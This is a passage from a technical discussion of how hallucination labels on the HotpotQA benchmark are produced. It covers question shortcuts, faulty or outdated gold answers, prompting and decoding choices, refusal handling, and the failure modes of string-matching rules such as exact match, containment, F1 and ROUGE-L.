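When a closed-book model gets a PopQA question wrong, it has usually failed to produce one particular fact. A wrong answer to a HotpotQA bridge question has more possible causes, and the label "hallucinated" does not distinguish them. If a model answers the Mother Love Bone question with "Green River", a band in which several of the group's other members had played, it may lack the *linking fact*, that Andrew Wood was the member who died. It may know this but lack the *final fact*, which band he came from. Or it may know both facts and fail to combine them.

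Researchers can check whether a model lacks a fact or failed to combine the facts by asking about each one separately. For the Mother Love Bone question, they would ask which member died just before *Apple* came out, and then what Andrew Wood's former band was. If the model answers both correctly, it has the facts but failed to combine them. If it gets only one right, it probably lacks the other fact.

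For *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) built 1,000 sets of single-hop sub-questions from HotpotQA's development set. A program split each question in two and looked for the bridge entity by checking which article's title appeared in the other article's paragraph. An annotator then corrected the sub-questions and their answers, and discarded questions that had a wrong gold answer or did not need both facts.

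They tested three of the best systems of the time, all of which had the paragraphs to read. Some wrong answers to the full questions had each of the causes described above, and in many cases the system missed both sub-questions. As shares of each system's wrong answers, judged by exact match, the results were:

| Sub-questions answered correctly | Likely cause | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
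| Both | Failure to combine | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Linking fact only | Final fact missing | 41% | 50% | 48% |
| Final fact only | Linking fact missing | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Neither | Both facts missing | 39% | 32% | 32% |

Failure to combine the facts was the clear cause of only about a tenth of the errors. The most common problem was a missing final fact. Some of these cases could be correct answers in the wrong words, which would be marked wrong on both the full question and the sub-question about the final fact because the two have the same gold answer. But when Tang and colleagues used a more lenient rule that accepts close matches, the share of errors with only the final fact missing stayed between 42% and 48%. The share with both sub-questions right rose slightly, to between 14% and 17%.

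These figures describe small systems from 2019 trained to find answers in text. "Missing" means that a system could not find the fact on the page, which is different from a closed-book model failing to remember it. The percentages therefore don't apply to closed-book models, though the sub-question method is easy to use with them.

In Liu and colleagues' results, a model that answers 93.4% of questions correctly with the supporting paragraphs can evidently combine two facts when both are in front of it. This is limited evidence that missing knowledge causes most of its closed-book errors, because combining two remembered facts may be harder than combining two written ones. A model that has to answer immediately must get from *Apple* to Wood and from Wood to Malfunkshun in its internal computation. If the prompt lets it reason in writing, it can write down "Andrew Wood" and then answer a simpler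 question about him. Two studies could therefore give the same model different labels on the same question only because one asked for a short answer and the other allowed written reasoning.

Some of the causes may also be harder to detect with a disagreement score. A model that never learned Wood's former band may give a different answer each time, while one that has learned both facts but consistently combines them incorrectly could keep giving the same wrong band.

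### Questions that need only one fact

The analysis above assumes the questions need two facts. Yang and colleagues judged that 6% of the questions they sampled could be answered from one paragraph, but two studies from 2019 suggest the true share is much larger.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that read each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it could not combine information from different paragraphs. It gave the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for sharing words with the gold answer, was 67 out of 100, compared with about 70 for the best system on the public leaderboard. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students had an F1 of 87 with all ten paragraphs, and another group had 82 with one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs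 removed.

To find out why, Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Finding | Share | Would the shortcut survive without paragraphs? |
|---|---|---|
| The question needs both facts | 27% | No shortcut |
| Only one paragraph is about the right kind of thing | 35% | No |
| Part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% | Yes |
| The question asks for a single fact | 8% | Yes |
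| The gold answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% | Does not apply |

The largest group of shortcuts depends on weak distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. A reader can answer without finding out which animal the reserve protects. A closed-book model can't use this shortcut because it isn't given the paragraphs, so it presumably has to recall that the reserve protects bonobos, unless it makes a lucky guess.

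Other shortcuts do not depend on the paragraphs. One question asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. Anyone who knows the company's founder can ignore the part about ships. Similarly, the nickname in the Cobra question from Yang and colleagues' table is enough to identify Dave Parker without the mention of the Pittsburgh Pirates. Such redundant conditions probably explain much of the gap between Yang and colleagues' 6% and the later figures, because they counted a question as needing two facts if it mentioned two conditions, whereas Min and colleagues checked whether a reader could ignore one of them.

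Even the Mother Love Bone question can probably be answered from a single paragraph. The paragraph about *Return to Olympus* says that Malfunkshun's singer, Andrew Wood, was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990.

Comparison questions have fewer shortcuts. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% always need both facts and 17% need only one. For another 36%, the number of facts needed depends on the answer. For example, if a question asks whether two things are both magazines, one fact is enough when the first is not a magazine.

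Combining these figures with the 21% share of comparison questions gives a rough estimate of how many questions need two facts in closed-book use. If all the questions with weak distractors need two facts once the paragraphs are removed, the share is 58% to 66% of the development set, compared with 31% to 38% in the distractor setting. HotpotQA is therefore a better test of combining facts without its paragraphs than with them, but even then at least a third of its questions test something simpler. The estimate relies on one sample of 100 bridge questions, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

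Jiang and Bansal reached a similar conclusion about the distractor setting by a different method. They found shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question is what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. A system can find the answer, the World's Best Goalkeeper, by searching for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" without identifying the father.

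To test whether systems did this, the researchers added misleading paragraphs. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed "Goalkeeper" to "Defender" and replaced the names that linked it to the question. The original answer was still the only correct one, but a system could no longer tell it from the false one by matching words. A standard system's exact-match score fell from 42% to 27%, so more than a third of its correct answers had apparently depended on a shortcut.

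The three systems that Tang and colleagues tested missed at least one sub-question in between 50% and 60% of the full questions they answered correctly. Some of those misses were only differences in wording, but the range was still about 38% to 49% under a more lenient scoring rule. For example, one system correctly gave 1999 as the year of a Guns N' Roses song that promoted an Arnold Schwarzenegger film, but named the wrong film when asked which one it was.

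A closed-book model may also use shortcuts. If its training text often mentions Mother Love Bone and Malfunkshun together, it could answer "Malfunkshun" without identifying Wood. A correct answer to a HotpotQA question is therefore weak evidence that the model knows both facts, and researchers who need to be sure have to ask the model the sub-questions.

### Attempts to close the shortcuts

Researchers first tried to replace the weak distractors. Min and colleagues chose new ones that were especially likely to mislead their single-paragraph system, and its F1 fell from 67 to 47. After they retrained it on questions with similar distractors, its F1 recovered to 60, probably because it had learned new shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal had more success with a system designed to work in two steps. Trained on misleading paragraphs and the supporting facts, it scored 47% on their harder test, about the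 same as on the original questions. Neither remedy affects closed-book studies, which do not use distractors.

Later datasets change the questions instead. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which generates questions from logical rules and a database of facts. Its creators claim that it ensures multi-hop reasoning. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes a dataset that joins single-fact questions when the answer to one appears in another, then keeps combinations that a reader should only be able to answer by following the whole chain. These designs should also help in closed-book work, but their creators tested them on systems that read passages, and selecting questions this way cannot rule out that a model has learned a direct association between the start and end of a chain.

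MuSiQue comes with sub-questions, whereas researchers using HotpotQA have to write their own or use the 1,000 sets from Tang and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) has a model answer MuSiQue's sub-questions in order, inserting each answer into the next sub-question, before it attempts the original question. Each of the 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set needs two, three or four facts.

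### One accepted wording

HotpotQA gives a single answer string for each question, usually copied from the paragraph, whereas MuSiQue also provides alternative names for its answers. A single string worked well enough when systems also copied their answers from the paragraph, but a model answering from memory has no access to the wording the worker chose.

For example, one question asks which Mexican and American actress Ethel Houbiers voices in French. The gold answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", because the Wikipedia article begins with her full name. A model that answers "Salma Hayek" is right, but its answer fails an exact comparison. It also fails the looser rule that Mallen and colleagues used for PopQA, which requires the reply to contain the whole gold answer.

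Other gold answers are even less likely to match. Yang and colleagues list "10th or even 13th century", "79.92 million" and "both men and women" among their examples. A model might give the right century or number without using these exact words. The gold answer to the question about Yodobashi is a list of three towns, which a model could correctly give in any of six orders. Yes/no questions, about 6% of the dataset, can instead match by accident, because a short word like "no" can appear almost anywhere in a longer reply.

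The experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests how often exact match rejects an answer because of its wording. The three systems answered between 53% and 63% of the questions correctly under exact match, and between 67% and 77% under the lenient rule, which accepted answers such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". About three in ten of the answers that exact match had marked wrong, or slightly more, were therefore close to the gold answer. The lenient rule may have let through a few real mistakes. However, all three systems could copy from the paragraph, so wording is probably a greater problem for closed-book models.

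People do not always agree on the wording either. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions and compared the original worker's gold answer with the closest new one. The average F1 was 91, so a small share of the gold answers differed from all the new ones.

Some researchers avoid the problem by reading the answers. In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) checked systems' answers to 25 development questions by hand and accepted "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" where the gold answer was "Firth of Clyde". Checking all 7,405 development questions this way would be very slow.

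### Answers from 2017

HotpotQA's facts come from a single day's copy of Wikipedia. Many will never change, such as which band Andrew Wood was in before Mother Love Bone, but the crowd workers often wrote questions in the present tense about living people and active organisations, and the answers to those can go out of date.

The question about the 2015 Diamond Head Classic refers to the basketball player Buddy Hield. The gold answer is the Sacramento Kings, his team when the workers wrote their questions. The Kings traded him to the Indiana Pacers in February 2022. A model whose training data covers the trade will name a newer team and be labelled "hallucinated", while a model trained on older data will be marked correct. Such labels penalise more recent training data, which could distort comparisons between old and new models.

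Numerical answers can also go out of date. They make up 8% of the answers in a sample of 100, and some describe things that change, such as populations or sales. Another 9% are dates, most of which don't change.

A paragraph may also be incomplete. For example, the gold answer to whether LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members is "yes". LostAlone had three members, and the Guster paragraph names three *founding* members, but Luke Reynolds joined Guster in 2010. A model that counts him will reasonably answer "no" and be marked wrong.

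### What a re-check by hand found

The most thorough check of the gold answers comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They gave 250 random HotpotQA questions, with the paragraphs, to a range of leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 questions as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written, and corrected the gold answers to another six that were clear. In total, 72 of the 250 questions (29%) were faulty. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for the whole development set is probably between 23% and 34%.

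One of the six questions asks which river in the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve is a good place to see a large African bovine bathing. The correct answer is the Mwabvi, but the gold answer is "Buffalo", which is the animal.

Earlier checks found far fewer faults. Yang and colleagues considered 2% of their sample unanswerable, and Min and colleagues found wrong or ambiguous answers in 4% of theirs. The rates for plainly wrong gold answers are similar, since six in 250 is 2.4%. Most of the difference comes from the 66 bad questions, because Vendrow and colleagues applied a much stricter standard. They wanted a set on which a perfect model would score 100%, so they removed any question with too many defensible answers to list. A question can fail this standard even if most models give the gold answer.

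For example, one question in Min and colleagues' sample asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The actress was Shirley Temple, who served as US ambassador to Ghana, Chief of Protocol and later ambassador to Czechoslovakia. The question has at least three correct answers, but the dataset accepts only one.

On the original 250 questions, 91% of the models' apparent errors came from bad questions or wrong gold answers. These errors exclude answers that another model, GPT-4o, had accepted because they differed from the gold answer only in wording. On the 184 questions left after the clean-up, four of the 24 models made no errors, and the worst made ten.

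The 91% figure applies to strong models that are given the paragraphs and rarely make real mistakes. A closed-book model makes many, so faulty questions must account for a smaller share of its errors. Suppose 155 of its 250 answers are marked wrong, roughly the error rate Liu and colleagues found, and 25 of those labels are false positives. Those 25 would make up 16% of its "hallucinations". The number of false positives could be lower, because a label is a false positive only if the model gave a correct answer, and a closed-book model gives fewer correct answers.

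It could also be higher, because the check missed some kinds of error. Nobody read a question if every model agreed with its gold answer, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers also did not count a gold answer as wrong for leaving out other acceptable wordings, so the 29% excludes problems like the one with "Salma Hayek Pinault". And the models were reading paragraphs from 2017, so they could agree with answers that are now out of date. The old article about Buddy Hield supports "Sacramento Kings", so models reading it would have had no reason to disagree with that answer, and nobody would have checked it.

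## Collecting model answers and labelling them by string matching

A label can be wrong even when the gold answer is right, because of how the researchers collected the model's reply or compared it with the gold answer. Each research group chooses its own methods for both steps, so two groups can ask the same model the same question and record opposite labels.

### Prompts and examples

The simplest prompt is the question alone. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) used it to collect closed-book answers to HotpotQA in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*. This is close to how people use chat models, but chat models tend to reply in sentences or paragraphs, and most of HotpotQA's gold answers are a few words long. Other researchers therefore ask for a short answer, or put a few example questions with short answers before the real one, as Mallen and colleagues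 did for the smaller models they tested on PopQA.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such examples by testing InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, on 301 questions from Natural Questions. The replies exactly matched a gold answer 12.6% of the time without examples and 33.9% of the time with 64 examples in the prompt. Two people also judged the replies, with a third settling disagreements, and they marked 71.4% correct without examples and 75.8% with them. The examples raised exact-match accuracy by 21 percentage points but accuracy as judged by people by only about four, so they mostly improved the form of the answers.

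Asking a model for short answers is less reliable than showing it examples of them. The models in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, often ignored an explicit instruction to keep their answers short. However, a model that copies the format of the examples cannot reason in writing before it answers.

### Greedy and sampled answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature, *T*. A token with probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), so a temperature below 1 favours the most likely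 tokens even more.

Suppose a model asked about Masahito Noto's sport gives "football" a probability of 0.6 and "baseball" 0.4. Greedy decoding always produces "football", which is labelled "correct". The model answers "baseball" in 40% of runs at a temperature of 1, 31% at 0.5, and about 2% at 0.1.

Greedy decoding gives each question one reproducible label, but it hides how close the model came to giving another answer. Sampling reveals this, and many services use it to answer their users. It can also produce more errors, since it sometimes selects an unlikely token. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that on another benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, the hallucination rate rose from 26% to 34% when researchers replaced greedy decoding with sampling only from the most probable tokens.

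A common compromise is to use both a high and a low temperature. *The Illusion of Progress* samples ten replies at a temperature of 1 for the detectors that need several replies, and labels one more reply sampled at 0.1, which is nearly greedy. The label then describes the model's most likely answer, even if some of the ten replies give a different one.

### Where to cut the reply off

Researchers also set a maximum number of tokens for each reply. If it is too low, the reply may end before the model gives the answer. For example, one HotpotQA question is about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died before *Apple* came out. A model might correctly reply "Andrew Wood, who had earlier sung in Malfunkshun". With a limit of five tokens, the stored reply would probably be "Andrew Wood, who had", and every matching rule would mark it wrong.

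A high token limit leaves room for explanations, further claims and repetition, which may contain the gold answer by accident or add false details to a correct answer. *HaluNet* (2025), which describes a detector that uses a model's internal signals, sets the limit at 50 tokens, long enough for every answer in its evaluation. Much shorter limits removed information that the detector needed, and longer ones helped only a little. Goldshtein and colleagues used 100 tokens for the models they ran themselves and 50 for GPT-4.1, which they used through OpenAI's service.

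### What to do with refusals

Some replies give no answer, like Llama's about the cathedrals named after St George. Researchers can count a refusal as wrong, drop the question, or label refusals as a separate class. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions and get 300 right. Model A gets 500 wrong and refuses to answer 200, while model B gets 700 wrong and never refuses.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
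|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 70% hallucinated | 70% hallucinated |
| Dropped | 62.5% hallucinated | 70% hallucinated |
| A third class | 50% hallucinated, 20% refused | 70% hallucinated |

Counting refusals as wrong is the simplest method, since the researchers do not have to recognise them. It makes sense for measuring how many questions a model can answer. In hallucination research, however, it makes the two models look equally bad, although B made 200 more false statements. *The Illusion of Progress* takes this approach even though its judge, a language model that checks whether answers are correct, first sorts refusals into a separate class.

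Dropping refusals removes the oddity but makes models harder to compare. If model A refuses mostly hard questions, it is scored on an easier set than model B. Labelling refusals as a third class keeps all the information and seems the best choice where practical, but someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. Programs that look for set phrases miss some refusals. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) reports that a human check of 48 replies from systems that answer from documents found two in which the software failed to treat wording like "the provided excerpt does not contain" as a refusal. Other replies, such as "I'm not certain, but probably football", are partly a refusal and partly an answer.

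### Ignorance and error

A model that answers a question wrongly may lack the fact, or may have it and fail to produce it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated the two cases by collecting six replies to each question. They gave the model three example questions, then took one greedy reply and five samples at a temperature of 0.5, each limited to five tokens. They recorded the model as lacking the fact if the gold answer appeared in none of the six replies and as having it if the answer appeared in all six. They set aside questions where it appeared in only some.

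The second stage covered only facts that the model had already given correctly. The researchers asked for them again with a different prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. Mistral 7B, for instance, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered "Pacific Ocean" when the question followed an instruction to be accurate and a single example.

They tried four prompts on three models with between seven and nine billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions:

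| Prompt | Known facts answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| An instruction to give accurate answers | 4–12% |
| A request written in the voice of an invented character | 4–13% |
| A story, with typing errors, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4–14% |
| Three examples with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France | 11–24% |

The 4–12% for the instruction to be accurate is the more informative result, because that instruction is about as harmless as a prompt can be. A single greedy answer would have made these facts look like gaps in the model's knowledge.

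Simhi and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of error respond differently to a remedy. They took 500 of each and added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only about 1–3% of the others. The difference follows partly from the definitions, since a model that has failed six times is unlikely to succeed on the seventh attempt. It is still useful for judging which errors a better prompt might fix and which require a search engine or another source.

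Six replies are a demanding test, because a model that gives the right answer nine times out of ten would get all five samples right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, only about 5% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions had both right and wrong replies, so the models were mostly consistent at this temperature. Versions of the test with different examples, temperatures, numbers of replies and length limits agreed with each other on 92–94% of questions on average. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when one version had no examples. High agreement shows that the test is stable, though all the versions could share the same mistakes.

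Two such mistakes are likely with PopQA and HotpotQA. A model that always guesses "football" for Japanese athletes would pass the test whenever the guess was right, and a model that answers "Salma Hayek" six times would fail it for leaving out "Pinault". If a model knew two facts but failed to combine them, the test would also record this as ignorance, so researchers using HotpotQA should apply the test to the sub-questions too.

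### Four matching rules

Programs usually clean up the reply and the gold answer before comparing them. The standard steps, which Kamalloo and colleagues trace to an earlier reading test called SQuAD, are converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation and articles. This makes "The Sacramento Kings." and "sacramento kings" identical.

*Exact match* accepts a reply if the whole reply equals a gold answer after the clean-up. The HotpotQA paper uses this rule along with token F1.

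*Substring containment* accepts a reply if a gold answer appears anywhere in it. This is the rule that Mallen and colleagues used for PopQA.

*Token F1* measures how many words the reply and the gold answer share. If the reply has *n* words, the gold answer has *g*, and they have *s* in common, then

F1 = 2*s* / (*n* + *g*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that are in the gold answer (*s*/*n*) and the share of the gold answer's words that are in the reply (*s*/*g*). If a question has several gold answers, the reply gets the highest of its scores against them.

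*ROUGE-L*, which came from research on automatic summaries, uses the same formula as F1, but *s* is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the gold answer is "Firth of Clyde" and the reply is "Clyde Firth", two words are shared, so F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. The reply reverses their order, so the longest shared sequence is one word and ROUGE-L is 2/5, or 0.4.

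F1 and ROUGE-L produce scores between 0 and 1, so researchers have to choose a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.5, to turn the scores into labels.

The reply "Andrew Wood, who had earlier sung in Malfunkshun" has eight words and contains the one-word gold answer, "Malfunkshun", so containment labels it correct. Exact match labels it hallucinated because the two texts are not identical. They share one word, so F1 and ROUGE-L are both 2/9, or about 0.22. This is below 0.3, so the threshold rules also label this correct answer as hallucinated.

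The length of the reply causes this result. If a reply contains the whole gold answer, its F1 and ROUGE-L are both 2*g*/(*n* + *g*), which is above a threshold *t* only if

*n* < *g*(2/*t* − 1).

When the gold answer is one word, a reply can score above 0.3 only if it has at most five words, and above 0.5 only if it has at most two. The four-word reply "He sang in Malfunkshun" passes a threshold of 0.3 but fails one of 0.5. In *The Illusion of Progress*, replies of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were correct.

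Valjakka et al. compared four 2024 papers on detectors, which use different ROUGE-L thresholds for counting an answer as correct. Qiu and Miikkulainen require a score above 0.3. Duan et al., Chen et al. and Yin et al. use 0.5, and Yin et al. repeat their tests at 0.3 to see whether the results change. Duan et al. and Chen et al. also use a separate score for similarity of meaning. None of these thresholds follows from the definition of ROUGE-L. To find the best threshold for their own data, Valjakka et al. tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and compared the resulting labels with human ones, but most studies have no human labels.

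### Kinds of error

Every rule makes mistakes, and the rules differ in which replies they get wrong. The last two columns of this table give scores, which a study with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would turn into labels:

| Gold answer | Reply | Is the reply right? | Exact match | Containment | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | Andrew Wood, who had earlier sung in Malfunkshun | Yes | Hallucinated | Correct | 0.22 | 0.22 |
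| Salma Hayek Pinault | Salma Hayek | Yes | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| no | I do not know | No, it is a refusal | Hallucinated | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Malfunkshun | It was Green River, not Malfunkshun | No | Hallucinated | Correct | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| U.S. Highway 60 | U.S. Highway 70 | No | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 0.67 | 0.67 |

String matching can mark a correct answer wrong because people, places and things often have several names. Kamalloo and colleagues found "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" in place of "B. R. Ambedkar", for example. A list of alternative names, like PopQA's, solves much of this problem. Numbers can also be written in different ways. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a predicted rise in sea level, where "0.5–1.4 m" and "50–140 cm" are the same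 answer but have an F1 of 0.

Containment can reject a reasonable answer because it is less detailed than the gold answer. If a question asks when Hawaii's star joined the US flag, both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are reasonable, but containment rejects the year when the gold answer is the full date. It does accept the full date when the gold answer is the year.

Some replies add extra words to the answer, as the one about Andrew Wood does. Exact match and the threshold rules reject that reply, while containment was designed to accept it. Removing punctuation can cause a similar mismatch within a word, because "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons", which does not match "napoleon".

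**Chance matches.** The refusal "I do not know" contains the letters "no" twice, in "not" and "know", so containment accepts it when the gold answer is "no". Requiring a whole-word match prevents this, and F1 and ROUGE-L already do so. But they can still accept a wrong answer that shares most of its words with the right one. "U.S. Highway 70" passes at both thresholds, even though the number is wrong, because the rest matches the gold answer. Bulian and colleagues found an even higher score for a wrong answer in computer science, where "P is not equal to NP" had an F1 of 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP".

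**Negated and incidental mentions.** A reply can contain the gold answer while rejecting it, as in "It was Green River, not Malfunkshun". HotpotQA's comparison questions are especially prone to this kind of false match because many of them name both possible answers. Asked whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, a model might reply that Lively was born before Conan Doyle. This is wrong but contains the gold answer, as would almost any full-sentence reply. About 21% of HotpotQA's development questions are comparisons. If yes/no questions make up 6 percentage points of that, roughly 15% of the development questions are open to this error.

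No string-matching rule can prevent mislabelling when the gold answers omit a correct answer, as with the producer of *The Faculty*. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of the Swiss scientist Daniel Bernoulli. A dataset accepts only one field for him, so the correct answer "mathematics" is labelled "hallucinated".

### How often people overrule the rules

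The best-known human checks of string matching date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. Bulian and colleagues had systems answer questions about SQuAD passages, and human raters judged 55% of the answers that failed exact match to be at least as good as the gold answer. The raters also accepted a sizeable share at every F1 level above zero, so an answer scoring 0.6 is not twice as likely to be right as one scoring 0.3.

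Kamalloo and colleagues checked 1,490 answers from 12 systems. Exact match would have labelled 87% of InstructGPT's replies as hallucinated when the prompt contained no examples. If every exact match was correct, about two thirds of those labels were false positives. Exact match also ranked the systems badly. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT came second to last under exact match but first under human judgment.

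They then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) had the same meaning as the gold answer in different words. These included answers with a few words added or missing (11.4% of the total), full sentences that contained the gold answer (10.1%) and other names for the same thing (9.3%). Questions with many possible answers accounted for 20.6%, differences in the level of detail for 15.0%, and ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers together for 14%. Containment would have accepted the full sentences but still rejected most of the rest.

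These rates look hard to reconcile with the check in *HACK*, where only one of forty answers that failed an exact comparison was right. Part of the explanation may be how often the models were actually wrong, which matters here as it did for HotpotQA's faulty questions. If exact match rejects a tenth of all correct answers, 47% of the "hallucinated" labels are false for a system that gets 90 of 100 questions right. For a system that gets 25 right, only about 3% are false.

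The accuracy of string matching also depends on the gold answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares string matching with human judgment for five systems on two datasets. On Natural Questions, string matching gave scores 5 to 20 points too low, and all five systems changed places in the ranking when people judged the answers. On TriviaQA, the scores were at most 5 points too low and the ranking stayed the same. TriviaQA's lists of alternative names probably explain much of the difference. PopQA also lists alternative names, but HotpotQA has a single gold answer per question and is likely to behave more like Natural Questions.

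*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) compared containment with human judgement on 100 TriviaQA replies from the model Falcon 40B. The majority verdict of its three authors agreed with the rule on 98. One of the two exceptions was a question about a labour of Hercules. The gold answer is "Magical Girdle", and the model wrote about "the girdle of Hippolyte", which is right, but the rule marked it as wrong. The other question asked which British prime minister was the first Earl of Stockton, and the model only repeated the question. The earl's title was among the accepted answers, so the rule marked the repetition as correct.

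A later check of ROUGE-L, in *The Illusion of Progress*, was less favourable. Three people judged 200 replies by Mistral 7B to Natural Questions, and they agreed with only 40% of the hallucination labels that ROUGE-L gave at a threshold of 0.3. The researchers had picked the 200 to include many cases where ROUGE-L and their judge model disagreed, so ROUGE-L's error rate over all replies should be lower.

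None of these studies reports a comparable check of containment on closed-book replies to HotpotQA. The 98% from TriviaQA is too high an estimate for HotpotQA, which has yes/no questions, questions that name both options, and no alternative names for its answers.

### Containment labels in a current study

In an October 2026 paper, Goldshtein and colleagues used string-matching labels to train and test GURI, a detector that uses the tokens a model considered at each step and their probabilities. Their appendix documents the labelling more fully than most papers do.

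For HotpotQA, the researchers gave three models the question alone and used greedy decoding. Generation normally stops when the model produces a special end token, but they turned this off, so every reply ran to exactly 100 tokens and included whatever the model produced after it had finished answering. They then converted the reply and the gold answer to lower case, with no other clean-up, and labelled the reply factual if it contained the gold answer anywhere. They had no separate label for refusals, which counted as hallucinated unless they happened to contain the gold answer.

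A model could therefore answer "Green River", end its reply, and get the label "factual" because the leftover text mentioned the gold answer, Malfunkshun. Containment only checks whether the gold answer is present, so extra text can change a label from "hallucinated" to "factual" but not the reverse. Goldshtein and colleagues point out the problem but have not measured its effect. Skipping the rest of the clean-up causes some correct answers to be labelled "hallucinated". For example, the answer "US Highway 60" does not contain the gold answer "U.S. Highway 60".

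The rule labelled these shares of the replies as factual:

| Model | HotpotQA, training | HotpotQA, test | TriviaQA, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 33.6% | 30.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | 26.6% | 58.7% |

All three models did about 3.5 points worse on the HotpotQA test replies. This fits how Yang and colleagues divided the dataset, since the test questions here came from the development set, which contains only hard questions. The gap between HotpotQA and TriviaQA is much larger, but part of it comes from the string-matching rule, which accepted any of TriviaQA's alternative names for an answer but only one string for HotpotQA.

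The gold answer "no" may account for a noticeable share of the "factual" labels in HotpotQA. Almost every English text of 100 tokens contains the letters "no", which occur in "not", "know", "now" and "another". If half of HotpotQA's yes/no questions have the gold answer "no", then about 3% of all replies, or roughly a tenth of those labelled "factual", get that label almost regardless of their content. Some of these replies will be correct, but the label does not distinguish them from the incorrect ones.

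The overall rates look reasonable. People who labelled HotpotQA replies for Valjakka and colleagues found hallucinations in 72.3% of them, and the containment rule found them in 70–75%. But the models were different, and two sets of labels can have the same total yet differ on many individual replies, because false positives and false negatives cancel out.

The researchers also sampled their 10,000 test questions at random, with replacement, from the 7,405 in the development set, which gives about 5,500 different questions on average. Greedy decoding should give a repeated question the same reply and label each time, so a faulty gold answer can count several times.

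### False answers written to order

String matching is necessary because nobody knows in advance what a model will say. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) avoided string matching by having a model write wrong answers deliberately. They gave ChatGPT 10,000 questions from HotpotQA's training set, each with the right answer and the relevant Wikipedia text, and asked it to write a plausible but false answer to each.

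The prompt described four kinds of error: contradicting the text, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion that the text does not support. Li and colleagues collected two false answers to each question, one with a single long prompt and one with a conversation that gave the instructions in stages. ChatGPT then chose the more plausible answer. One question is about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative", and the stored false answer is "Labour Party".

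In the resulting dataset, every question has one right and one wrong answer, so the two classes are the same size. Researchers can use it without running a model to collect answers or comparing strings. ROUGE-L could not have labelled these answers reliably, since the prompt's example of a false answer, "U.S. Highway 70", scores 0.67 in the table of errors.

The labels still depend on ChatGPT having followed its instructions. Li and colleagues used human labellers for another part of the benchmark but don't describe using them to check the false answers to HotpotQA questions. The instruction to be too general or too specific is especially risky, because an answer like "a British party" would be vague without being false.

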